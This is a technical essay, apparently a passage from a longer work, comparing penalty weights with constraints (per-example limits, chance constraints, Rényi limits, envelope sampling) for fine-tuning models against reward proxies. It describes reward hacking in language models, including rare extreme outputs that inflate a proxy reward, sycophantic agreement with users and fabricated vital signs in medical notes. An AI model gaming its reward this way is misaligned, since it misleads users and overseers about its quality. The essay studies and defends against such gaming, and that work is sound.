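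The reward also determines which examples get worse. Suppose the reward from each reference example grows with the square root of the extra loss on it, as in the earlier example, but ten times as fast on the 1% of examples where some trick works. With an average allowance of 0.02 nats, the total reward is highest when the loss rises by about 1 nat on each of those examples and by about 0.01 on each of the others, so 1% of the data uses about half the allowance.

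We should therefore judge a threshold by the worst behaviour it allows. A fixed penalty on the average loss has the same weakness, because an extra nat of loss adds the same amount to the penalty whichever example it comes from.

### A limit on every example

One response is to constrain each example separately. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own multiplier, which rises while that example violates its limit, and adds the squared penalty of the augmented Lagrangian.

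The tests covered three tasks. A ranking model had to prefer short passages while still scoring the relevant passage above the irrelevant ones. A second model had to decide when to call a software tool, and a third had to refuse harmful requests without becoming less helpful. The table shows the average constraint loss among the worst 5% of test examples, so lower is better.

| Task | Fixed penalty | Limit on the average | Limit on each example |
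|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking passages | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Calling tools | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Tightening the average limit did not help. When Hounie and colleagues doubled the average margin required between relevant and irrelevant passages, the figure for the worst 5% rose from 112 to 145. They write that larger penalties also leave the worst cases largely unchanged, but their full results are less clear, since raising the weight from 1 to 10 cut that figure from 112 to 21.

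The ranking numbers exaggerate the advantage of per-example limits, because the models with average limits gave scores on a much wider scale. Mean reciprocal rank does not depend on scale, and equals 1 when the relevant passage always comes first. It was 0.74 with the better of two per-example limits, and at most 0.64 with any average limit or penalty tested. The gain was smaller on refusals. The per-example model and the strictest average-limit model both refused practically every harmful test request. On ordinary requests, a judge preferred the per-example model's answers to the original model's 45% of the time, compared with 41% for the average-limit model. A rate of 50% would mean no loss of helpfulness.

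Training with per-example limits stores only one more number per example, and a pass through the ranking data took no longer than with an average limit. But each example comes up only ten times in ten passes, so its multiplier has few chances to adjust. The squared penalty probably does much to enforce the limits. When Hounie and colleagues reduced the multiplier's step size from 1 to 0.001 without the penalty, mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.71 to 0.49, whereas with the penalty it stayed above 0.72 for step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1.

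Some examples have wrong labels or are too hard for any model to satisfy, so the method can also relax individual limits, with a quadratic penalty for doing so. As Hounie and colleagues lowered the penalty coefficient from 20 to 10 to 5, the refusal rate fell from 73% to 49% to 21%.

### A limit on the share of failures

A chance constraint limits how many examples may get much worse. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses one to keep a language model safe while it learns a new task. In the paper's main runs, at most 5% of the safety examples may have a loss more than 0.1 nats higher than they had under the model before fine-tuning.

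They also prove that a limit on the average cannot do this job.

Counting failures gives no gradient, so they replace the count with a ramp. Each example contributes

max(0, 1 + 10 × (rise in loss − 0.1))

This is more than 1 whenever the loss has risen by more than 0.1, so if the average contribution is at most 0.05, no more than 5% of examples can have a rise that large. With these numbers, the formula simplifies to ten times the rise, or zero if the loss fell. The constraint they ran therefore limits the average rise to 0.005 nats, counting improvements as zero, so easy examples can no longer make up for hard ones. The ramp also limits how much the loss can rise on the worst 5% of examples, which a plain count would not.

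Before each step, the method checks whether the ordinary update would exceed the remaining slack. If so, it subtracts just enough of the constraint's gradient to prevent that. It carries no multiplier from one step to the next. The guarantee is only approximate in practice, because the method estimates both the slack and the gradient from small batches.

Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned safety-trained models on tasks where half the training examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. The table shows the results for Qwen-3.5-4B on school mathematics. SafeGrad, a rival method, removes conflicts between the task gradient and a safety gradient.

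| Training | Harmful responses | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Chance constraint | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The constraint kept harm near its starting level but eliminated most of the gain in mathematics. On an easier task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, it reduced accuracy by less than two points. Keeping harm near its starting level can still be a poor result, since Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 79% of the test prompts before fine-tuning and the constraint was designed only to stop that figure from rising.

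The experiments did not compare the chance constraint with an ordinary limit on the average loss, so they do not show how much the chance constraint itself adds. In a sweep over its three settings on the sentiment task, the share of harmful responses stayed between 30% and 35%, even though some settings were so strict that the starting model violated them. This suggests that the exact share of permitted failures matters little here.

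Each training step took 282 milliseconds, compared with 137 for ordinary fine-tuning, because the method needs a separate gradient for the constraint. A version with a learned multiplier avoids computing that separate gradient. It did about as well on sentiment, but in the mathematics comparison 38.0% of its responses were harmful, against 30.3% for the original method.

### Passing in training and failing on new data

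Both methods enforce their limits on the training examples, and a component can satisfy those limits without behaving well on new ones. Hounie and colleagues report two such failures. On one safety dataset, per-example constraints clearly changed the training losses but left the test losses almost identical. On a set of preferred and rejected answers, the constrained model ranked 5% more of the training pairs correctly than another method did, but it did no better on the test pairs.

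Memorisation can make the constraint appear satisfied when it is violated on new data. Suppose the component has partly memorised the reference data, so its loss is 1.95 on those examples and 2.05 on new ones. With a threshold of 2.02, the loss measured in training is 0.07 below the threshold, so the multiplier falls. The loss on new data is 0.03 above the threshold, and nothing in the training run corrects it.

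The developer can instead split the reference data in two, train the parameters on one part and update the multiplier with the other. Cotter and colleagues proposed this in 2019 for classifiers with fairness and similar constraints. In the example, the violation of 0.03 would then raise the multiplier. The multiplier is a single number, so it can memorise little of the second part, whereas a network with millions of parameters can easily memorise the first.

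The split does not always solve the problem, because a higher multiplier only puts more weight on examples the component may already have memorised. If the extra weight no longer lowers the loss on new data, the multiplier keeps rising, as it does with an infeasible threshold. The remedy is more reference data or stronger regularisation.

The split also does not combine well with per-example constraints. A multiplier for one example works only by changing how much the component trains on that example, so the example cannot be held out. A developer who wants some of both could use one multiplier per category of example and update it with held-out examples from that category.

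Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty has the same problem. It also has no multiplier that could be adjusted using held-out data to correct the run.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Held-out reference data usually come from the same source as the training data, so they cannot reveal gaming on other kinds of input, such as the relay's captions. A limit on KL divergence from the starting model can cover those inputs, but a change small enough to stay within the limit can still be harmful.

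*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, gives the simplest case. If the reference model is equally likely to produce two outputs, the proxy reward alone determines which one the trained model is more likely to produce. With a KL weight of 0.5, a worse output whose proxy reward is one point higher becomes about seven times as likely as the better one.

How much damage gaming can do within a given limit depends on how large the reward's errors can get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed from heavy-tailed rewards. The chance of a reward above x shrinks at least as fast as some exponential function of x when the tail is light, but more slowly when it is heavy, which makes extreme values much more likely.

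If the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any KL limit above zero and any target average reward, some model provably stays within the limit and exceeds the target. It raises its average through very rare outputs with extremely high rewards.

For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, so the average reward is 1.5. The table shows what happens when a model instead produces rewards above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before.

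| Rewards produced more often | Old frequency | New frequency | Gain in average reward | KL divergence | Rényi divergence, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| Above 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 | 16.1 |
| Above 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 | 20.7 |

The gain stays the same while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. If the rewards instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0024 could raise the average reward by at most 0.07.

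Kwa and colleagues show that when true quality is light-tailed and errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can grow without bound under a KL limit while true quality ends up no better than the starting model's. A KL penalty has the same problem, because the penalty on these models is close to zero at any weight.

The theorem applies to language models because each new token simply extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. It does not require the errors to be independent of quality. But it shows only that such models exist. Training may never find them, particularly if exploits are so rare that the starting model never produces any.

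Kwa and colleagues add a less formal argument that applies when developers set a KL threshold. A model at its limit can still increase the proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme, and it can offset the extra divergence by exploiting less often or letting the quality of its ordinary answers slip. Once the proxy reward is large, the model loses less by letting quality slip. They therefore expect quality to end up near the starting model's, but this prediction comes from a toy model and they did not test it in training.

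The reward models examined did not look heavy-tailed. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B Chat were approximately normal. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards found a best score of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Producing that sequence 1% of the time would require over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it cannot rule out better exploits.

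Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening a KL penalty keeps improving true quality if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and if quality has no upper bound. Real errors probably do depend on quality. For example, if the reward model is accurate about very good and very bad answers but makes large errors on middling ones, selecting for a very high reward mostly finds middling answers with large errors. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence explains the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

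### Replacing the divergence or the reward

Zhang and colleagues propose limiting Rényi divergence instead of KL. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average ratio of the new probability to the old, taken over the new model's outputs. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio instead, so a huge ratio on a rare output affects it less. In the table, the Rényi divergence rises as the exploits get rarer. An order-2 limit of 0.1 would exclude all three models and cap the gain in average reward at 0.28.

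Their theorem gives a finite bound on the gain in proxy reward for any Rényi limit. This rules out runaway rewards but does not guarantee that quality improves. The theorem covers many heavy-tailed distributions, but not ones with tails as heavy as the example's. The example's bound of 0.28 holds instead because the variance is finite.

The experiments used a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, trained with a small reward model and evaluated with a stronger one. Raising the rewards to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs made them heavy-tailed. The score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10.

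This supports the theory, but penalty strength confounds the comparison. Every run used a penalty weight of 1, and for any two distributions, Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is at least as large as KL, so the Rényi runs had a stronger penalty. A heavier KL penalty might have prevented some of the collapse. The runs also used fixed weights, so they did not test a Rényi threshold.

Changing the reward may be simpler. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this kind of failure. Capping rewards is harmless if extreme values are always errors, but causes new problems if some are real. For instance, a trading system with capped rewards would receive no extra penalty for losses beyond the cap. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes the reward model to score unfamiliar responses conservatively, and reports that training against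 it needs no KL term.

### Collecting reference data where gaming happens

Even a chance constraint depends on the reference loss capturing the behaviour it is supposed to protect. Entesari and Fazlyab found a case where it apparently did not. They started from a version of Qwen-3.5-4B with stronger safety training, which gave harmful responses to 20.4% of test prompts. After fine-tuning on the sentiment task under their constraint, the rate rose to 37.8%. They conclude that the loss on their safety examples did not fully capture the extra safety. They also kept the thresholds they had chosen for the weaker starting model, and a tighter one might have helped.

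More reference data of the same kind might not fix this. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies which outputs a developer should pay experts to label before training a model against an automated judge. If experts label only the starting model's ordinary outputs, they miss the rare ones that the judge overrates, and training then makes those outputs common.

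Their method, envelope sampling, labels outputs that optimisation would favour:

1. Train a trial version of the model against the current judge.
2. Sample outputs from the trial version, giving extra weight to its rarer ones.
3. Have experts label those outputs, and use the labels to correct the judge.
4. Train the original model against the corrected judge.

In one test, a model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation against the judge and 37.7% after. The error rate was still above 33% with 256 labels on ordinary outputs, but was 2.1% with 256 labels from envelope sampling.

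A second test used summaries of medical appointments and a judge that rewarded complete notes. The researchers corrected the judge with only eight labelled notes. When those eight were ordinary notes, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. With envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0%, and the notes still became more complete by the original judge's standard. The reference labels came from another language model instead of physicians, so the result depends on that model detecting the inventions.

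Dandapanthula and colleagues corrected the reward rather than constraining a reference loss, but the same approach should help developers choose reference data. In the relay, a short trial run on captions would have revealed "punk", and the developer could then have added human translations of those captions to the reference data before the real run. The theory behind envelope sampling assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which developers usually cannot verify. Fixing one exploit may also make another more attractive, so a developer may need to repeat the trial run.

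### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer who has to decide whether a component is fit to use should ask for four things:

1. The reference loss on held-out data, with its uncertainty. These data should have played no part in training the parameters, updating the multiplier or choosing the final version. A loss of 2.015 with a standard error of 0.005 looks like a pass at a threshold of 2.02, but the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 2.023.
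2. The change in loss on each held-out example, compared with the starting model. The reviewer should look at the worst 1% and 5%, and read some of those outputs. If a random sample of 300 examples contains no serious failures, the true failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. A sample of 60 supports only a limit of 5%.
3. The multiplier's history. If it stayed at zero, either the reward did not conflict with the reference loss or the reference data missed the places where it did. A multiplier that was still climbing at the end points to a limit the component could not meet. If it was oscillating, the reviewer should check the exact version that the developer plans to use. A high, steady multiplier means that breaking the limit would earn a lot of reward, so the worst examples deserve a closer look.
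4. A measure of true quality that is independent of training. People, or a judge that training never used, should rate the whole system's outputs at several points in the run. The sample should include typical outputs and the ones with the highest rewards, where gaming is most likely to show. If the reward keeps rising while these ratings fall, training has passed the proxy point, even if the reference loss never exceeded its threshold.

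## Whether thresholds are easier to choose and defend than weights

Advocates of thresholds claim that developers need fewer training runs to find a good threshold than a good weight, and that a threshold is easier to justify to a manager, customer or regulator. Several experiments are relevant to the first claim, although the researchers counted training runs and did not observe anyone choosing a threshold or weight. The second claim is supported mostly by argument.

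### Meeting a limit that someone has already set

Ramirez and colleagues measured how much work tuning takes. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and wanted it to keep at most 50% of its connections active. The penalty version added c times the active share to the loss. They tried a low and a high value of c, then kept trying the midpoint on a logarithmic scale until the active share was within one percentage point of 50%.

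| Run | Penalty weight c | Active connections | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

The search took seven runs. An earlier paper that Ramirez co-wrote solved the same problem in one run with a learned multiplier. In the timing tests, a penalised run took 8.17 minutes and a constrained run took 8.30, an overhead of 1.6%. Seven penalised runs would therefore take about 57 minutes. On a second, much smaller task, the overhead was 5.2%. At these overheads, the constraint takes less time overall whenever the penalty needs more than one run.

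The count of seven depends on the stopping rule, though. Run 2 already met the limit, while the final network is slightly over it. Ramirez and colleagues write that overshooting to 25.3% hurts performance, but training accuracy at that point is only 0.02 points below the final network's. A developer who needed only a small, accurate network could have stopped after two runs. Interpolating between runs 4 and 5 would also have made run 6 unnecessary, since it gives a weight of about 0.226, close to the final one.

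The second task was a classifier for 400 points, half in each class. Its average predicted probability for class 0 had to be at least 70%, so it had to get some points wrong. Ramirez and colleagues took 20 numbers between 0 and 100 and used each one both as a penalty weight and as the step size of a multiplier. The table shows five of these numbers.

| Value | Class 0, as a weight | Accuracy | Class 0, as a step size | Accuracy |
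|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 59.6% | 96.25% |
| 0.00215 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.50% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% |

Fifteen of the 20 step sizes gave a result within a point of the target, and none of the weights did. The largest successful step size was more than 40,000 times the smallest.

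Nearly all the successful runs ended with a multiplier of 1.83, which falls between two of the weights on the grid. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer sweep might find a weight that works, but it would have to be quite fine. The run with a step size of 0.001 stopped with a multiplier of 1.63 and a class 0 probability of 59.6%, so changing the weight by 0.2 seems to move the probability by about 10 points. The weight would therefore have to be accurate to about 1% to bring the probability within one point of the target.

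It is less certain that a wide range of step sizes would work in ordinary training. The classifier used all its data at every step, so its multiplier was not exposed to batch noise, which a large step size amplifies. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) reports a reinforcement-learning method that is much more sensitive to its setting ρ, which controls both the multiplier's step size and the strength of a squared penalty. After a million training steps, the average score over ten tasks was 57.5 with ρ at 0.1, 30.8 with ρ at 0.01 and 47.6 with ρ at 1. After three million steps, the score for 0.1 had dropped to 43.9 while the score for 1 had risen to 58.0. The best setting therefore depended on how long training lasted, a weakness that fixed weights also have.

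Ramirez and colleagues argue that a bad weight means solving the wrong problem, while a bad step size means solving the right problem poorly. The distinction is fair, but either mistake uses up training runs. The practical advantage of the constraint is that a developer can often see when the step size is bad. In the classifier task, every step size that failed left the probability visibly short of 70%.

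These results agree with the image-compression tests by van Rozendaal and colleagues, where one constrained run reached the requested error. When someone else supplies the limit, a constraint usually meets it with less work than a weight. But Ramirez and colleagues fixed their limits at 50% and 70% before training, so their experiments don't measure how hard it is to choose a limit.

### Choosing a limit from scratch

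Offline reinforcement learning is a test of that harder case. An agent, such as a robot controller, learns from a fixed log of past actions and their results, without trying anything new. The log serves as the reference data. Training raises the agent's predicted reward, but those predictions are unreliable for actions unlike the logged ones. Training therefore also has to keep the agent close to the log, and nobody knows in advance how close is best.

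*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) compared a threshold on that distance with a fixed weight. The threshold version came from BEAR, an earlier method that adjusts a multiplier during training. For each of four simulated robots, the researchers tried five thresholds (from 0.015 to 1.5) and five weights (from 3 to 300), each with six learning rates. Each version therefore had 30 settings, and both ranges spanned a factor of 100. For each robot, they kept each version's setting with the best average score across the robot's five logs.

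The fixed weight had a small but consistent advantage. The next table averages the scores Wu and colleagues report for BEAR and for a fixed-weight version with the same distance measure. The two also differ in how they combine several reward predictions, which made little difference in most of the separate tests.

| Robot | Threshold (BEAR) | Fixed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,015 | 2,412 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,326 | 6,168 |
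| Hopper | 1,476 | 1,902 |
| Walker2d | 2,536 | 2,857 |

The fixed weight was ahead on 18 of the 20 logs. Hopper is the exception, because BEAR's average there includes a zero from training that diverged. BEAR was slightly ahead on the other four Hopper logs.

Because the tuning budgets were equal, this is better evidence about choosing a number than most of the comparisons that favour constraints. However, the scores measured only reward. No one needed the robot to stay within a particular distance of the log, so the distance was a preference in Ramirez and colleagues' sense, and they too would recommend a penalty for it. Later work also used penalties. For example, *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes TD3+BC, which adds the squared difference from the logged actions to the agent's loss.

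Wu and colleagues also show that an unequal comparison can mislead. KL divergence looked worse when they reused settings tuned for another measure of distance, but the difference disappeared once they searched for settings separately for each measure.

In their search, they could run every finished agent on the simulated robot, which real offline training does not allow. The agent's own reward predictions were a poor guide to its actual score. A developer without a simulator can still measure the distance from the log and check it against a threshold, but has no good way to tell which threshold or weight gives the best agent.

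Researchers who like constraints admit that the right level can be hard to know. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* that it is difficult to work out beforehand how much effort a robot's motors will need for a task. A minimum reward is hard to set for the same reason, since the developer has to know what reward is achievable. Familiar units make a threshold easier to read but help only a little in choosing it. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten runs to find their proxy points, and shifting the thresholds by 10% in either direction made the results worse.

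### Safe RLHF against seven weights

The best-known comparison for language models is in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method that Pandit and colleagues later criticised. The experiments started from Alpaca-7B and used a cost model that gave harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. The constrained version used a learned multiplier to limit the average cost, while the penalised version subtracted a fixed weight times the cost from the helpfulness reward, with weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100.

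GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with the original model's. Weights of 5 or more, and of 0.5 or less, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but made the other worse. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but improved the model less than the constraint did. Dai and colleagues present the win rates only as points on a plot, so the size of the constraint's advantage is hard to judge.

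The count of seven attempts for the penalty and one for the constraint may overstate the constraint's advantage, because it leaves out any runs used to choose the threshold, the multiplier's starting value and its step size. The two versions also scaled their objectives differently. The constrained version divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so a large multiplier does not make the whole training signal larger. The penalised version's formula, as written, has no such division, so a weight of 100 also makes the signal far larger than the KL penalty that holds the model near its starting point. Some of the extreme weights may have failed for that reason, and not because they set the wrong balance between helpfulness and harm.

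The constraint beat every weight on the grid, which is also odd because the theory for language models suggests that some fixed weight should come close to the constrained solution. That weight may lie between the grid values, or a multiplier that changes during training may take a better path, as GECO's seems to have done with autoencoders.

Dai and colleagues trained the model in three rounds, and their settings changed along the way.

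| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step size | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed weight on the reference loss | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The last row matters most for the general problem of combining a reward with a reference loss. Safe RLHF computes a reference loss on examples of instructions and good answers, and gives that loss a weight set by hand. Safe RLHF did more than any other project to bring constraints into RLHF, but it does not constrain this loss, which is the most important quantity to protect in this kind of training.

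Some other comparisons favour the constraint only because the penalty was a weak baseline. In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), a team of agents has to collect data and then reach its final positions. The agents took about 18 steps with a learned multiplier, 28 with no penalty, and 106 with one large fixed penalty for failing. The only positive weight tried did worse than a weight of zero, so it was a bad choice, and a smaller one might have done much better. The training curves in *Universal Image Restoration via Internalized Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) likewise compare learned multipliers only with coefficients fixed at 0 and 1.

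### Limits that ignore the scale of the reward

A fixed weight stops working when someone changes the units of a reward. Abdolmaleki and colleagues designed their method to avoid this. For each objective, it first works out how the agent would behave if it pursued that objective alone, but it lets the behaviour move only a KL divergence of ε from the current behaviour:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(predicted reward / η)

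Here η is a temperature, which the method sets so that the change stays within the limit. Training then fits the agent to the combination of these separate behaviours. If a developer multiplies one reward by 20, its temperature also becomes 20 times larger, so the new probabilities stay the same.

They demonstrated this with an agent that had three actions and two rewards. When the rewards had similar scales, weights and limits led to the same choices. After they multiplied the first reward by 20, the weighted agent took the best action for the first reward even when the weights favoured the second, while the agent with limits behaved as before.

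In larger tests, they gave each method a range of settings and measured the hypervolume of the results. Hypervolume is larger when a set of agents offers better and more varied trade-offs, and its values can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Weights tried | Limits tried | Hypervolume, weights | Hypervolume, limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid running while saving energy | 100 | 100 | 6.4 million | 7.1 million |
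| Robot hand pressing a block gently | 10 | 15 | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| Robot hand turning a dial gently | 10 | 15 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Robot hand orienting a peg | 1 | 1 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Humanoid copying human movement | 5 | 6 | 0.00000386 | 0.00000341 |

The limits did better than the weights on the running task, where both had the same number of settings. On the next two tasks the limits had 50% more settings, so their small gains there are weaker evidence. In a simpler treasure-hunting game, the limits found all ten of the best trade-offs and the weights found eight. But the limits had 303 settings and the weights had 101, and Abdolmaleki and colleagues expected a better choice of weights to find the other two.

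On the running task, they also made the energy penalty ten times larger without changing the three weights or the three limits. The weighted agents no longer ran well, but the agents with limits still did. A developer who knew about the change could have divided the weight by ten to compensate, so limits help most when the penalty's scale is unknown or drifts during training.

However, these limits are not thresholds on results. A limit of 0.01 on the energy objective does not specify how much energy the robot will use. Multiplying every limit by the same moderate factor usually produces much the same agent, because only their ratios matter. The limits behave like weights without units, so they are convenient for expressing a preference but cannot guarantee a particular result. Dividing each reward by its typical size before weighting it, as some earlier multi-objective methods do, would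 bring some of the same benefit.

### What a stated limit allows others to do

Ramirez and colleagues argue for thresholds on grounds that don't depend on tuning effort. A stated limit, they say, is a claim that is either true or false, so other people can check it and dispute it. Relaxing the limit changes the stated problem, while lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as much but can pass for routine tuning. Their example is a classifier that is supposed to have no fairness gap between groups. A developer who trains it with a penalty might accept a small gap in return for accuracy, then report only the accuracy.

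BEAR shows that a threshold, unlike a weight, gives other researchers a limit to check, but that training with a threshold does not guarantee that the agent meets it. BEAR's developers recommended a threshold of 0.05. Wu and colleagues noticed that the multiplier kept rising during training at that setting, which implied that the agent almost never met the limit. They concluded that BEAR was in effect applying a large penalty.

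The benefit therefore comes from publishing a limit and checking it, which a developer can also do with a fixed weight. Constrained training makes this more likely because the developer has to set a limit before training starts, but the developer may still not publish it.

A weight is sometimes easier to defend than a threshold. Suppose a delivery robot earns $2 for each parcel and its electricity costs 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the reward is in dollars, the right weight on electricity is 0.30, and anyone can check it against the bill. A limit of 5 kilowatt-hours a day would need a separate justification. Reference losses rarely have a market price, so their weights can seldom be defended this way.

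### How a threshold can mislead

A threshold can be precise and still be arbitrary. The digit network was allowed to keep at most 50% of its connections, yet it lost almost no training accuracy when it kept only 25%. The developer has a reason for the 50% limit if it came from the memory of a particular phone. If it was just a round number, a customer learns very little from knowing that the network meets it.

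A threshold's units can also make it seem stricter than it is. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model so that a response's cost translates into a predicted probability of harm. A cost of 0 means 50%, and a cost of −3 means about 5%. But the threshold limits the average cost, so a threshold of −3 does not guarantee that only about 5% of responses will be harmful. If half the responses have a cost of −8 and the other half have a cost of 2, the average cost is −3 and the average predicted probability of harm is 44%.

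People can check a count of harmful responses much more easily than the figure used in training. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round of training. The later rounds also trained on new prompts that researchers had written to attack the model, so the drop cannot all be credited to the threshold. A developer could defend the harmful-response rate in public more easily than the figure used in training.

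A developer can loosen an inconvenient threshold by raising the number or by changing what is measured. Anyone who kept a copy of the old threshold can see that it rose from 2.02 to 2.03, but the second kind of change is harder to spot. Suppose the reference loss is 2.03 on 1,000 examples and the hardest ten have a loss of 4 each. Dropping those ten as "bad data" lowers the average to 2.01, so the component now passes at 2.02 even though it hasn't changed.

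Some of those ten examples may really be bad, so a rule against ever changing the data would be too strict. In a workable promise, the developer specifies the version of the reference data, the exact measure and the component it applies to, and records a reason for each later change. Safe RLHF made its limit stricter by changing it from 0 to −3, but the change appears as one line in a table of training settings. A change that loosened the limit could have appeared the same way.

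### Publishing the price along with the threshold

A threshold also doesn't show how much reward the developer gave up to meet it. The multiplier measures this tradeoff as the extra reward per unit of extra threshold. In the example with reward 4x and reference loss x², the multiplier is 4 at a threshold of 0.25, so raising the threshold by 0.01 would increase the reward by about 0.04.

| Threshold | Reward estimated from the multiplier | Actual best reward |
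|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.80 | 1.79 |
| 0.25 | – | 2.00 |
| 0.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |

At a threshold of 1, the estimate would be 5, while the actual best reward is 4.

Even in the cosine problem, where the multiplier fails as a weight, it still gives the correct rate at which the best achievable value of the objective improves as the limit is loosened. Loosening the limit from 0.50 to 0.51 improves that value by about 0.006, as expected from the multiplier of 0.577. A developer can therefore report the multiplier as this rate without showing that the problem is convex, provided that training has found the best solution and settled there.

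Readers will usually need a constraint's effect on the loss expressed in a more familiar measure, such as accuracy. The classifier's multiplier of 1.83 means that lowering the required probability from 70% to 69% would reduce its loss by about 0.018, but few people could say whether that is a lot. The drop in accuracy is easier to judge, from 99.75% without the constraint to 84.25% with it. Loss and accuracy can also disagree. In the digit experiment, the penalty weights imply that cutting the active connections from 50% to 39% raised the training loss by roughly 0.04, yet training accuracy did not fall.

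Some training methods require converting the multiplier before it shows how much the main objective would change if the limit were loosened. Van Rozendaal and colleagues divided the error by its threshold, so their multiplier gives the change per 100% loosening of the limit, and a developer would divide it by 100 to get the change per 1%. With the bounded weights of Moskovitz and colleagues, the rate of change is the weight on a reward divided by the weight on staying close to the pretrained model. If the multiplier is still swinging or climbing when training stops, it does not yet measure this rate.

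A penalised run gives the same information in a different order, because the developer chooses the penalty weight first and measures the resulting loss after training. With either method, publishing both the weight and the loss would let outsiders question the choice. A customer who wanted a limit of 0.20 could see that it would reduce the reward by about a tenth, and could argue that the stricter limit was worth the reduction.
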